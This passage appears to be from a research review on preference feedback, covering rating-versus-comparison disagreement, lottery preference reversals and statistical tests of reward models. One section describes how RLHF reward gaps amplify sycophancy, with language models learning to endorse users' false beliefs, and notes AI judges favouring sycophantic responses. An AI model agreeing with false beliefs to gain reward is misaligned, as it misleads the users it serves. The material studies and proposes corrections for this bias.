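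*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an older study, found much more disagreement. People rated responses by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, and separately compared the same responses in pairs. The ratings and comparisons gave different results for 58% of 500 pairs, including every pair that was a tie by one method but not by the other. For comparison, two answers drawn at random from "first", "second" and "equal" would differ 67% of the time. Agreement was also low between people using the same method. In comparisons, one annotator's answers matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called it a tie.

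Bansal and colleagues concluded from reading examples that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accurate ones when comparing responses, which suggests a direction for the bias. Their conclusion was a qualitative impression, and in the human comparisons they found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses.

They also showed that the response mode can affect which system looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same response mode could therefore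 miss a bias specific to that mode.

Some disagreement between ratings and comparisons is inevitable, because people also change their answers when they repeat the same task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so for 74% of the preferences they had first called strong and 59% of those they had called slight. If people have a stable favourite in each pair and pick it 80% of the time, they will give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A rating and a comparison with this much noise would disagree about 32% of the time even without bias.

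The overall rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bias. A better test, like Lichtenstein and Slovic's with P-bets and $-bets, would count how often the longer response wins the comparison but gets the lower rating, and how often the reverse happens.

Comparisons may be less noisy than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts judged the same paintings both ways. Their agreement was 0.80 with comparisons and 0.70 with ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). These figures measure only how well the experts agreed with one another, so they can't show whether either method favours a certain kind of painting.

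Researchers have measured a consistent bias in AI judges, which many developers use in place of people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), language models were told to judge only how well a response followed instructions, but they leaned towards assertive, wordy and sycophantic responses when comparing two. When they scored each response separately, adding such features changed the verdict far less often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a pattern closer to noise. Two OpenAI models gave paired responses nearly equal scores on average, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners in direct comparisons and often changed their pick when the comparison was repeated. Neither experiment shows what human raters would do.

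### How a small lean towards agreement grows

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Because this preference favours a recognisable kind of response, a reward model can learn to score that kind higher, as in the earlier example of raters who liked Z's format.

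The paper then calculates how such a bonus affects the reward by pairing every response that agrees with a false belief with every response that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average reward of agreeing responses exceeds that of correcting ones by the average log-odds, across these pairs, that raters choose the agreeing response. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in every pair, the reward gap is 0.2.

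Developers next train the language model to produce high-reward responses while keeping its behaviour fairly close to the original. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s × reward), where s is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A reward gap of 0.2 then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2s). The table shows the effect on a model that originally agreed with a false belief half the time.

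| Strength of optimisation (s) | Share of responses that agree with the false belief |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |

A lean of 5 percentage points in the labels can thus become a lean of 38 points in the model's behaviour. The effect is smaller if the model rarely agrees with the false belief to begin with. An initial agreement rate of 1% would rise to only about 7% at a strength of 10.

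Developers can also generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. If every agreeing response had an even slightly higher reward than every correcting one, picking the best of four would raise the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 94%.

To see whether real reward models have such gaps, the researchers tested three public ones trained on human comparisons. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-reward response from larger samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

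The rewards favoured agreement on a large minority of prompts, and optimisation can amplify that preference. They favoured correction on most prompts, so the results don't show a general preference for agreement. Part of the preference on the minority may come from style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, and the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone.

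Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that feedback makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but they did not test this.

A misspecified learner can learn rewards that lean the opposite way. In the earlier example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the average log-odds favour the agreeing responses by 0.316, but the best-fitting rewards put them 0.066 below the correcting ones. The paper proves that this can't happen if the model fits well enough. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a lean of 0.2 is certain to keep its direction if the predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 1.8 percentage points on average.

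Even when the reward model fits perfectly, raters can choose agreement over correction most of the time while agreeing responses have a lower average reward. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses are tactful and beat any correction 65% of the time, while the other 20% are crude flattery and win only 5% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing response in 53% of its comparisons with corrections. Compared with corrections, the reward is 0.62 higher for tactful responses and 2.94 lower for flattery, so agreeing responses average 0.09 lower than corrections.

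Very weak optimisation would make this model slightly less sycophantic. At a strength of 1, however, flattery almost vanishes but tactful agreement becomes more common, so the model goes from agreeing 50% of the time to 60%. To predict how training will change a model, developers need to look at the highest rewards in each group as well as the averages.

The researchers propose correcting the bias by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. With a uniform gap of 0.2, the penalty would be 0.2. This removes the bonus even if every comparison contains it, whereas giving less weight to suspect comparisons would not. The method needs a program that reliably recognises agreement with a false belief. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it on a trained model.

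### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain prefer responses that validate the user's feelings at once and put off giving advice. This would be another consistent bias, but the hypothesis has not been tested. In their illustration, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response. This raises the response's overall share from 50% to 53% and its reward by 0.12 relative to the alternative. The numbers are assumptions, and the evidence that data workers are strained comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses.

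Raters who share an employer and a workload may also shift their answers in the same direction. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their answers are as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

The proposed audit would test finished models for signs of this bias. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline cases between emotional support and refusal. Researchers would collect at least five responses to each prompt and measure, for example, how soon a response validates the user's feelings and its ratio of validation to redirection. The hypothesis predicts a strong effect on prompts about distress and almost none on neutral ones, whereas a model trained to be generally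 warm should be warmer on every kind of prompt.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in Tulu's preference training, so the pilot can test the measurements but not the effect of strain on human raters. Even a clear result in another model would not identify the cause, since a company might have deliberately trained for emotional warmth. A direct test would need either records of individual raters' choices and working conditions over time, which companies keep private, or an experiment comparing people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions.

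## How have preference-reversal studies tested whether the remaining error is random?

Studies of chatbot feedback have rarely recorded which way people's answers move. Researchers who study lotteries have done so since 1971, because they disagree about whether people who choose the P-bet and then put a higher price on the $-bet are biased or merely erratic. In each test, the researcher assumes that every person has one stable preference and makes only random errors, predicts the answers that would result, and checks whether real answers differ. How much a test can detect depends on the data and on the researcher's assumptions about the errors.

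### Counting reversals in both directions

The oldest test, known as McNemar's test, compares the number of classic reversals with the number of opposite ones, in which someone chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher. If random errors cause both equally often, the split should resemble that between heads and tails in fair coin tosses. Among 15 reversals, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then have a probability of about 3.5%.

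Lichtenstein and Slovic based their version on an explicit model of error. A person truly prefers the P-bet with probability p, chooses the wrong bet with probability r, and puts the higher price on the wrong bet with probability s. Someone who makes both mistakes is consistent again, so a reversal requires exactly one:

P(classic reversal) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

P(opposite reversal) = (1 − p)(1 − r)s + pr(1 − s)

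Subtracting one from the other gives

P(classic) − P(opposite) = (2p − 1)(s − r)

Random errors therefore produce classic and opposite reversals equally often only if half of the people prefer each bet, or if choices and prices are equally error-prone. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the P-bet, 5% of choices are wrong and 35% of price rankings are wrong. Classic reversals then occur 27% of the time and opposite ones 9% of the time, even though nobody is biased. Classic reversals are more common because most of the mistakes are in prices, and most of the people who make them prefer the P-bet.

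Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments with 261 students in total and tried to solve for p, r and s in each. As Braga explains in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, the equations required p(1 − p) to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.27, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered 0.25 close enough, which makes p one half, and then rejected the model because the reversals were far from balanced. The probability of such an imbalance was below 1% in every experiment.

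Braga objects that the earlier test covered only the special case in which p is one half, and instead looked for the values of p, r and s that fit each experiment best. For the main experiment, these were p = 0.12, r = 0.46 and s = 0. Under these values, nearly all the students prefer the $-bet and their prices always rank the bets correctly, but they choose between the bets almost at random. Braga rejected the model for all three experiments because even the best-fitting values fitted the data poorly.

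The original conclusion therefore holds only against this model of error. The model gives everyone the same chance of choosing wrongly, however strongly they prefer one bet, and Braga's review of later experiments finds this assumption particularly inadequate. Braga also proposes a model in which people make no mistakes but their tastes vary from one question to the next. It can reproduce the results of many experiments exactly, including the imbalance, but Braga considers the patterns of taste it needs hard to justify.

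Braga also warns that researchers often report the counts in a misleading way, by comparing the share of P-bet choosers who reverse with the share of $-bet choosers who do. Suppose everyone ranks the P-bet first 20% of the time, in choices and prices alike, and each answer is independent. The two kinds of reversal are then equally common, each occurring 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). But 80% of people who choose the P-bet reverse, compared with 20% of those who choose the $-bet. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to express both kinds of reversal as shares of all answers.

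### Repeating the questions

Researchers can't estimate how noisy a person's answers are from a single answer, so later researchers asked the same questions several times. Someone who chooses wrongly with probability r gives two different answers to the same question with probability 2r(1 − r). A person who changes their answer 18% of the time therefore has an error rate of 10%, assuming they are right more often than wrong.

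In *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, Schmidt and Hey (2004) had people tackle risky choice problems on five occasions, making choices on three and stating selling and buying prices on the other two. They fitted an extended error model to the answers and classified a considerable fraction of the reversals as pricing errors, with choice errors playing a minor role. They also concluded that the tendency to give extra weight to the unit of the answer was not a significant explanation on its own.

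Repeating the questions measures how often people contradict themselves, so it can miss a mistake they make every time. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives an example. A student was asked three times to choose between bet A, an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise losing 150, and bet B, a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise losing 100. He chose B each time. He also bid for each bet three times, offering 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B. Whichever bet he truly preferred, he ranked the two wrongly all three times, either in his choices or in his bids. If each ranking is more likely to be right than wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of three such mistakes is below one in eight. However, he is only one person, and Lichtenstein was interviewing him because his answers conflicted.

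Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, repeated questions to test another explanation, that people's choices and prices might both be accurate but their preferences might form a cycle. For example, someone might prefer the $-bet to £8, £8 to the P-bet and the P-bet to the $-bet. Researchers can look for such cycles using choices alone, but random errors can also produce apparent cycles.

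Loomes and Pogrebna give an example of how random error can look like circular preferences. They imagine 100 people who like the two bets equally and value both at exactly the same sum of money, but whose choices are noisier when they involve the $-bet. If a researcher happens to offer a somewhat larger sum, 27% will still take the $-bet over the money, but only 7% will take the P-bet. The cycle that matches the classic reversal then has a probability of 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%, and the opposite cycle 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 2.6%. The researcher can expect a split of about 12 to 3, which would count as evidence of circular preferences on McNemar's test.

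To avoid this, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum that each person found exactly as good as each bet. In their first experiment, people chose between a bet and nine sure sums, from £4 to £12, four times each. They mixed these questions with others so that people were less likely to remember their answers. The estimate for a bet was

£3.50 + £0.25 × (number of times the person chose the bet)

Someone who chose the bet in 18 of the 36 questions therefore valued it at £8. The researchers then checked whether the person chose the bet with the higher estimated value more often in eight direct choices between the two.

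In the second experiment, people also valued the bets directly, four times each. They moved a slider, which always started at zero, until it showed the sum they considered as good as the bet. The instructions didn't mention buying or selling.

| Experiment | Source of the values | Classic reversals | Opposite reversals | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: 30% chance of £40, 70% chance of £15 | Repeated choices | 9 | 1 | 101 |
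| Second: 25% chance of £50, 80% chance of £12 | Repeated choices | 12 | 1 | 184 |
| Second: same bets | Median of four direct valuations | 117 | 1 | 184 |

Reversals almost disappeared when both the values and the ranking came from choices, so circular preferences can explain only a small part of them. Reversals returned when the values came from a slider. Of the 117 people with classic reversals, 85 gave the $-bet a median value above £12, the most the P-bet can pay, and still chose the P-bet all eight times.

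The sizes of the errors are also evidence against pure noise. On average, people valued the $-bet at £18.32 with the slider but at £6.55 in their choices. Each person gave four slider values for this bet, and the standard deviation of those four values averaged £4.32, much less than the £11.77 gap between the slider and choice averages. For the P-bet, the average values were £8.87 with the slider and £8.18 in choices. The limited range of sure sums can't explain the gap for the $-bet, because people chose a sure £11 over it 85% of the time.

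This test makes few assumptions about the shape of the noise. It assumes that the chance of choosing a bet falls as the sure sum rises, that repeated answers are independent, and that the median direct valuation is close to the person's true value if the error is random. Its main drawback is the number of questions it needs. Each experiment required about 144 choices to cover only one pair of bets, and four repetitions still give only a rough estimate for each person.

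### What random error alone can produce

In most experiments, participants answer each question only once, so researchers can't estimate how noisy any one person's answers are. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore worked out every combination of choices and valuations that stable preferences could produce under various assumptions about the noise. A valuation here is any answer that names the amount at which two options are equally good, such as a selling price.

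In the simplest case, someone compares a lottery with a sure sum. Their valuation is the lottery's true value plus noise, as in the earlier model of prices. In a choice, they take the sure sum if it exceeds the lottery's true value plus a separate draw of noise.

The researcher then compares the percentage of cases in which people choose the safe option, here the sure sum, with the percentage in which their valuations favour it, meaning that they value the lottery at less than the sum. The first percentage minus the second always equals the share of classic reversals minus the share of opposite ones. Testing whether the two kinds of reversal are equally common is therefore the same as testing whether the two percentages are equal.

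Classic and opposite reversals are equally common if choices and valuations have identical noise, but their noise may differ. Suppose a lottery is worth $18 to someone and the alternative is a sure $20. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $2 in choices and $8 in valuations. The person chooses the sure sum 84% of the time, but values it above the lottery only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, they make a classic reversal (choosing the sure sum but valuing the lottery more) 34% of the time and the opposite reversal 10% of the time. If the sure sum were $16, they would choose it 16% of the time and value it above the lottery 40% of the time, so opposite reversals would be more common. Noise moves both percentages towards 50% but not past it, so the direction of the imbalance depends on which option the person prefers as well as on whether choices or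 valuations are noisier.

Noise that averages to zero can still move a percentage past 50% if it isn't symmetric. Suppose a lottery is worth $20 to someone and the sure sum is $21.

- **In choices,** the lottery seems worth $19 nine times out of ten and $29 the tenth time.
- **In valuations,** it seems worth $22 nine times out of ten and $2 the tenth time.

Both sets of impressions average $20, but this person takes the sure sum 90% of the time, and 90% of their valuations favour the lottery. If the errors are independent, 81% of their pairs of answers are classic reversals and only 1% are the opposite reversal. Lopsided noise can produce any pattern, so a researcher who assumes only that the noise has a mean of zero can never reject stable preferences from these percentages.

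With symmetric noise, both percentages must fall on the same side of one half, because the person's true value is the median of their answers in each mode. This also holds for asymmetric noise if errors above and below the true value are equally frequent in each mode, whatever their size.

Even this weaker condition might fail for real prices. Loomes and Pogrebna recount a 1986 argument by MacCrimmon and Smith that someone unsure what a $-bet is worth has more room to err upwards than downwards. A price for a 25% chance of £50 can be as high as £50 without being absurd, but it can't be below zero.

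### Applying the rule to groups

The rule about one half holds for a single person with symmetric noise, but most experiments report only group percentages, which can violate the rule even if every member of the group follows it.

In a hypothetical group, half the people prefer the safe option and always choose it, but their valuations favour it only 60% of the time. The other half prefer the risky option, and their valuations never favour the safe one, but they choose the safe one 40% of the time. Overall, the group chooses the safe option 70% of the time while its valuations favour it only 30% of the time, because the people who prefer the safe option have noisy valuations and those who prefer the risky option have noisy choices.

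Assuming that everyone has the same noise rules out this example but not all others like it. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe option by $1 and 40% prefer the risky one by $20. They choose without error, but the difference between their two valuations is off by $5, up or down with equal probability. The group chooses the safe option 60% of the time, but its valuations favour that option only 30% of the time, because the error reverses half of the small preferences and none of the large ones. To guarantee that a group obeys the rule, O'Donoghue and colleagues also have to assume that tastes are symmetric around their average.

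O'Donoghue and colleagues tested these predictions on two sets of experiments. The older set comes mainly from *Magnitude effects in preference reversals*, a meta-analysis that Lu published in 2026. It lists 462 experiments from 54 studies with the necessary percentages. A research assistant checked the original publications, confirmed the numbers for 33 studies, corrected them for nine and could not reconstruct them for the other 12. This left 314 experiments. O'Donoghue and colleagues then added nine that compared single choices with price lists. The average experiment had about 100 people.

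The newer set contains 424 experiments, averaging 161 people each, from two studies that McGranaghan and colleagues designed to investigate other questions about risk. In each experiment, the same people made choices and gave valuations.

People chose the safe option more often than their valuations implied, which is the classic direction of reversal, in 232 of the 323 older experiments (72%) and 341 of the 424 newer ones (80%). The table shows the share of experiments that contradict stable preferences under different assumptions. The first figure in each pair is the share outside the permitted range, and the second is the share so far outside it that sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

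| Assumptions | Permitted percentages for choices and valuations | Older experiments | Newer experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical noise in both modes | Equal | – / 67% | – / 55% |
| Symmetric noise | At most 50 points apart | 11% / 3% | 1% / 0% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to taste | A narrower range around equality | 16% / 9% | 4% / 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to taste, and symmetric tastes | Both on the same side of 50% | 45% / 20% | 23% / 12% |

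In the classic direction, an experiment falls outside the "narrower range" in the third row if V is less than both C/2 and 2C − 100, where V is the percentage for valuations and C is the percentage for choices.

For the last row, O'Donoghue and colleagues used a test of whether two quantities have the same sign. It measures how far each percentage lies from 50% in standard errors:

z = (observed share − 0.5) / √[observed share × (1 − observed share) / number of people]

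The sign test rejects stable preferences only if the share of choices and the share of valuations favouring the safe option are on opposite sides of one half, and both are more than 1.645 standard errors away from it. Suppose 100 people choose and 100 give valuations. If 62% of choices and 45% of valuations favour the safe option, the ordinary test rejects equality, because the shares differ by about 2.4 standard errors. The sign test doesn't reject stability, because 45% is only one standard error below one half. It would reject stability if only 38% of valuations favoured the safe option.

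With samples of this size, an experiment fails the test only if at least 59% of people favour one option in their choices and at least 59% favour the other in their valuations. An experiment that passes may therefore still contain considerable bias. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe 80–90% of the experiments as consistent with stable preferences, which is a weaker claim than that preferences were stable. If all the assumptions held in every experiment, at most about 5% should fail by chance. The actual failure rates of 20% and 12% suggest that at least one assumption is wrong in a substantial minority of experiments.

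Some well-known results violate more than this rule. In the earlier example with bets paying 4 or 40, 71% chose the safer bet but no more than 33% priced it higher. These percentages lie on opposite sides of 50%, and 33 is below both half of 71 (35.5) and twice 71 minus 100 (42). But they are only 38 points apart, so symmetric noise could still explain them if it varied with people's tastes in the right way.

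The results of Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment violate even the most permissive rule. People chose the P-bet 80% of the time, but only 25 of the 184 participants (14%) gave it the higher median valuation. This 66-point gap is larger than symmetric noise can produce in any mixture of people with stable preferences, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess.

### Asking the same people in both modes

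The group percentages omit most of the information in people's valuations. Someone who values a lottery at $19 and someone who values it at $2 both count as preferring a sure $20. When the same people also made choices, researchers can use the dollar amounts themselves.

The average valuation is an estimate of what the lottery is worth to the typical person. If preferences are stable, and tastes and noise are symmetric, most people should take a sure sum above this average and refuse one below it. The newer experiments mostly fit this prediction. People chose the safe option 64.5% of the time when it was better than the average valuation required it to be, and 36.4% of the time otherwise. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the answers into 40 groups by distance from the average, and the share choosing the safe option was on the predicted side of one half in 38 of them.

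Even if errors are random, people whose own valuation equals the sum on offer won't necessarily take it half the time, because a high or low valuation is often partly noise. Suppose a lottery is worth $20 to the average person, and true values and valuation noise both have a standard deviation of $5. Someone who states $30 probably values the lottery at about $25, so they should take a sure $30 more than half the time. Someone who states $10 probably values it at about $15, so they should usually refuse a sure $10.

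O'Donoghue and colleagues checked this using 3,280 answers in which a person's valuation was close to the offer. When the offer was better than the average valuation, people took the safe option 63% of the time, as predicted. But when the offer was worse, they took the safe option 55% of the time, although the prediction was less than half. Only 22 of 40 groups were on the predicted side.

To measure the size of the discrepancy, they added the assumption that tastes and noise follow bell curves. Each person then has a threshold in choices, the sum above which they take the money. A person with an above-average valuation will usually have an above-average threshold too, though by a smaller amount because part of their valuation is noise. This leads to a probit regression, which converts a score into a probability using the cumulative normal curve Φ:

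P(take the safe option) = Φ[α + β₁ × (offer − average valuation) + β₂ × (offer − own valuation)]

The intercept α is the score when the offer equals both the average valuation and the person's own. Suppose a lottery's average valuation is $35 and we look only at people who also valued it at $35. If their preferences are stable, they should choose a sure $35 over the lottery half the time, which makes α zero. If they choose it 64% of the time, α is about 0.35, and their choices are more cautious than their valuations.

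The two slopes convert this score into money:

average value in valuations − average value in choices = α / (β₁ + β₂)

If the slopes add up to 0.07 per dollar, an α of 0.35 means that the average valuation is $5 higher than the average threshold in choices. The regression can separate α from the effect of the offer only if there are several different offers for the same lottery. The newer experiments provide these in 84 groupings, each with one valuation question, four or six different offers, and an average of 815 people.

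The probit test rejected equal average values in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%). That test uses the sample's average valuation in place of the true one, which can make gaps look smaller than they are, so O'Donoghue and colleagues also estimated all the quantities together by maximum likelihood. This version rejected equality in 69 groupings (82%).

The tests on group percentages had found little wrong with the same data. The results differ partly because linking each person's answers shows how choices change with both the offer and the person's own valuation. They also differ because a grouping combines several experiments and has about five times as many people as one experiment. A researcher planning a new study would benefit from both linked answers and a larger sample.

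The gaps had no overall direction. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of the groupings in the probit estimates and 48% in the maximum likelihood estimates. The type of comparison mattered much more. In the table, a positive gap means choices were more cautious. The gaps are in dollars of expected value, because an extra dollar of prize money is worth less when the chance of winning it is small.

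| Comparison | Groupings | Average gap, probit | Average gap, maximum likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure sum and a lottery with two outcomes | 14 | $2.14 | $2.03 |
| Sure sum and a lottery with three outcomes | 20 | −$1.63 | −$3.27 |
| Two lotteries | 50 | $0.17 | −$0.45 |

Unequal noise can account for much of why 80% of these experiments lean the classic way even though the gaps have no common direction. In 70% of the answers, the offer was worse than the average valuation, so most people should have preferred the risky option. The choices were also about twice as variable as the valuations, which moves their percentages closer to 50%. Suppose a lottery is worth $30 on average and the offer is $25. With standard deviations of $28 for choices and $13 for valuations, which are close to the average estimates, 43% of people choose the safe option but only 35% of valuations fall below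 $25. The imbalance is in the classic direction even though the average value is the same in both modes.

Schmidt and Hey had found that errors in choices mattered little, so whether choices or valuations are noisier may depend on the lotteries and on how people state their valuations. The estimates also imply that people's underlying preferences when choosing and when valuing have a correlation of at least 0.36 on average, whereas Collins and James found almost no correlation between their risk estimates for the two tasks.

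The lack of an overall direction depends on which questions McGranaghan and colleagues asked. People stated the sure sum that was as good as a lottery in only five of the 84 groupings. In the others, they stated a prize that would make two options equally good. None of the groupings repeats the 1971 procedure, in which people put a separate cash price on each of two bets. The result shows that choices aren't always more cautious than valuations, but it is weak evidence against the idea that people overprice $-bets.

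O'Donoghue and colleagues found one pattern that resembles the classic finding. After accounting for the type of comparison, they found that the lower the risky option's chance of winning relative to the safe one's, the more cautious choices were compared with valuations. Going from a relative chance of 90% to 10% moved the gap by about $17 toward more cautious choices, before the adjustment for expected value.

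### Testing the assumptions

Each of these tests examines stable preferences together with assumptions about noise and taste, so a rejection means that at least one of them is false but doesn't show which. The probit test, for example, assumes normal distributions, noise that is independent of taste, and errors in choices that are independent of errors in valuations. At least one of these assumptions is doubtful, because the valuations weren't symmetric. After each grouping's average was subtracted, the median valuation was $2.77 above the mean.

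Passing a test doesn't prove that the error is random either. The probit and maximum likelihood tests compare average values, so they could find no gap if half the people were more cautious in choices and the other half in valuations. Stronger assumptions let a test detect smaller biases, but they also create more ways for an unusual pattern of noise to look like a bias.

*Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) examined the common assumption that each option has its own amount of noise, regardless of what people compare it with. In the experiment, 138 students chose between a $-bet (a 25% chance of £40) and each of a series of alternatives. They made the same comparisons with a P-bet (either a 90% or a 65% chance of £10), and answered each question at least three times.

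One series of alternatives consisted of sure sums from £4 to £10, and the other of lotteries with a 10% to 25% chance of £60. As the alternative improves, people choose the bet less often. The more gradual the decline, the noisier their choices. If the noise came from the bet itself, the bet that produced noisier choices in one series would also do so in the other.

The opposite happened. Choices were noisier for the $-bet than for the P-bets when the alternative was a sure sum, but noisier for the P-bets when the alternative was one of the long shots for £60. Butler and colleagues conclude that the noise depends on the comparison, and that models which ignore this can misjudge people's preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating the noise separately for each mode and each grouping. They still assume that the noise stays the same as the offer changes within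 a grouping. An experiment would have to repeat the same choice at each offer to check this directly.

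## Can the same tests be run on a learned reward model?

The tests on lotteries compare people's answers with what random error alone would produce. A reward model supplies its own version of this benchmark, because it gives a probability for every comparison. For a single comparison, the residual is therefore

residual = label − predicted probability

The label is 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 if the rater chooses B. When the model gives A a probability of 73%, the residual is 0.27 if the rater chooses A and −0.73 if the rater chooses B. If raters choose A in 73 of 100 such comparisons, the residuals add up to zero. If they choose A in 80, the residuals average 0.07, so the model's probability for A is 7 percentage points too low.

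An auditor can rarely detect a bias towards long responses by checking whether the residuals tend to skew towards the longer response, because training removes that pattern from the residuals.

### Why the obvious check fails

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and length. At the best fit, the following holds for every feature in the model:

sum over all comparisons of residual × (feature of A − feature of B) = 0

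If the sum for length were positive, the learner could improve its predictions by giving length more weight, so it does this until the sum is zero.

For example, suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A model that can measure length gives the longer response a bonus of 0.41, so it predicts 60% and its residuals average zero. If the model can't measure length, it predicts 50%, and raters choose the longer response 10 percentage points more often than predicted. The check therefore detects the bias only when the model hasn't learned it.

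Most neural reward models end in a layer that takes a weighted sum of features the network computes. If training reaches the optimum, the same equation holds for each of those features, and length is easy for a network to compute. A model with a separate reward for each response can hide any bonus attached to a response, as the example of X, Y and Z showed.

In practice, developers often stop training early or penalise large weights, so the residuals may still show some pattern, but it can mislead. If a penalty shrinks the length bonus from 0.41 to 0.30, the model predicts that the longer response will be chosen 57.4% of the time, 2.6 points below the observed rate. An auditor might conclude that the model gives length too little weight, when it has learned about three quarters of a bias towards longer responses.

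Some data sets fit the Bradley-Terry model by design, such as those whose preferred responses come from a good generator and whose rejected responses come independently from a poor one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the poor one. Suppose responses differ only in whether they contain a list, and the good generator writes lists 60% of the time and the poor one 20%. The model scores lists 1.79 higher than plain text, even if lists have nothing to do with why one generator is better, and checking the residuals would not reveal this.

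### What the reward cannot absorb

A standard reward model scores a response from the prompt and the response alone. If answers also depend on who gave them, or on which response came first, at least part of that effect usually stays in the residuals.

| Source of misfit | What the data must record | Status of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation order | Which response came first | Standard in sports statistics and on some leaderboards |
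| Annotator | Who gave each answer | Standard for checking annotators |
| Session | When each answer was given, with some items repeated | Standard as a check on consistency |
| Cycles among responses | At least three responses to a prompt, compared in a loop | Standard in statistics |
| Response mode | Ratings and comparisons of the same responses | Standard for lotteries, a proposal for reward models |

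Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, explains which effects an analyst can estimate separately from the rewards. The model is

log-odds of choosing i over j = r(i) − r(j) + γ × z

where z describes the particular comparison. For presentation order, z is 1 if i comes first and −1 if j does. Since the same response can come first on one occasion and second on another, the analyst can estimate γ. If z is instead the length of i minus the length of j, this is impossible. Raising γ and lowering the reward of each response in proportion to its length leaves every probability unchanged.

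Yan also simulated what happens when the learner leaves out an order effect. Each pair of items was compared once, and the lower-numbered item always had the advantage. The error in the standard model's scores did not shrink as the number of items grew, while a model with a term for the order effect was much more accurate.

Grouping residuals by annotator can show that one person favours long responses more than the others do, but it can't detect a bias that all of them share, because the model fits the average annotator. Similarly, if everyone prefers reassuring answers late in the day, grouping residuals by session will show this only if the data also contain morning sessions. Testing individual annotators also takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in one annotator's choices, an auditor needs about 190 of that person's comparisons.

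### Testing for cycles

Cycles leave residuals because, as Xing puts it, a scalar reward cannot encode them. Statisticians have tested for them since at least 1940. The number of independent loops that a test can use is

number of pairs compared − (number of responses − 1)

Two responses to a prompt give no loops. If every response is compared with every other, three responses give one loop and four give three independent loops. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their test statistic is always zero without loops, so it can't detect any misfit.

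A common measure of misfit is Pearson's chi-squared statistic. For each pair, the analyst calculates

number of comparisons × (observed share − predicted share)² / [predicted share × (1 − predicted share)]

and adds up the results. In Xing's example of uneven attention, each of the three predictions was wrong by 13 points. With 100 comparisons of each pair, this adds up to about 24. Chance alone would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the misfit is obvious. With ten comparisons of each pair, the total would be only about 2.4 before chance variation, and the test would detect the misfit roughly a third of the time.

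Kendall and Smith's 1940 test counts cases in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It would not detect a problem in Xing's example, because the majority picks the better response in every pair. Singh and Davidov's test uses the size of each discrepancy as well as its direction. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons of each pair and two cycles, their test detected the misfit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the 1940 test. Each comparison in the simulation had a winning margin, like the difference in points in a basketball game. They also give a version for the Bradley-Terry model, but they consider it unsatisfactory because it doesn't account for the yes-or-no form of the answers.

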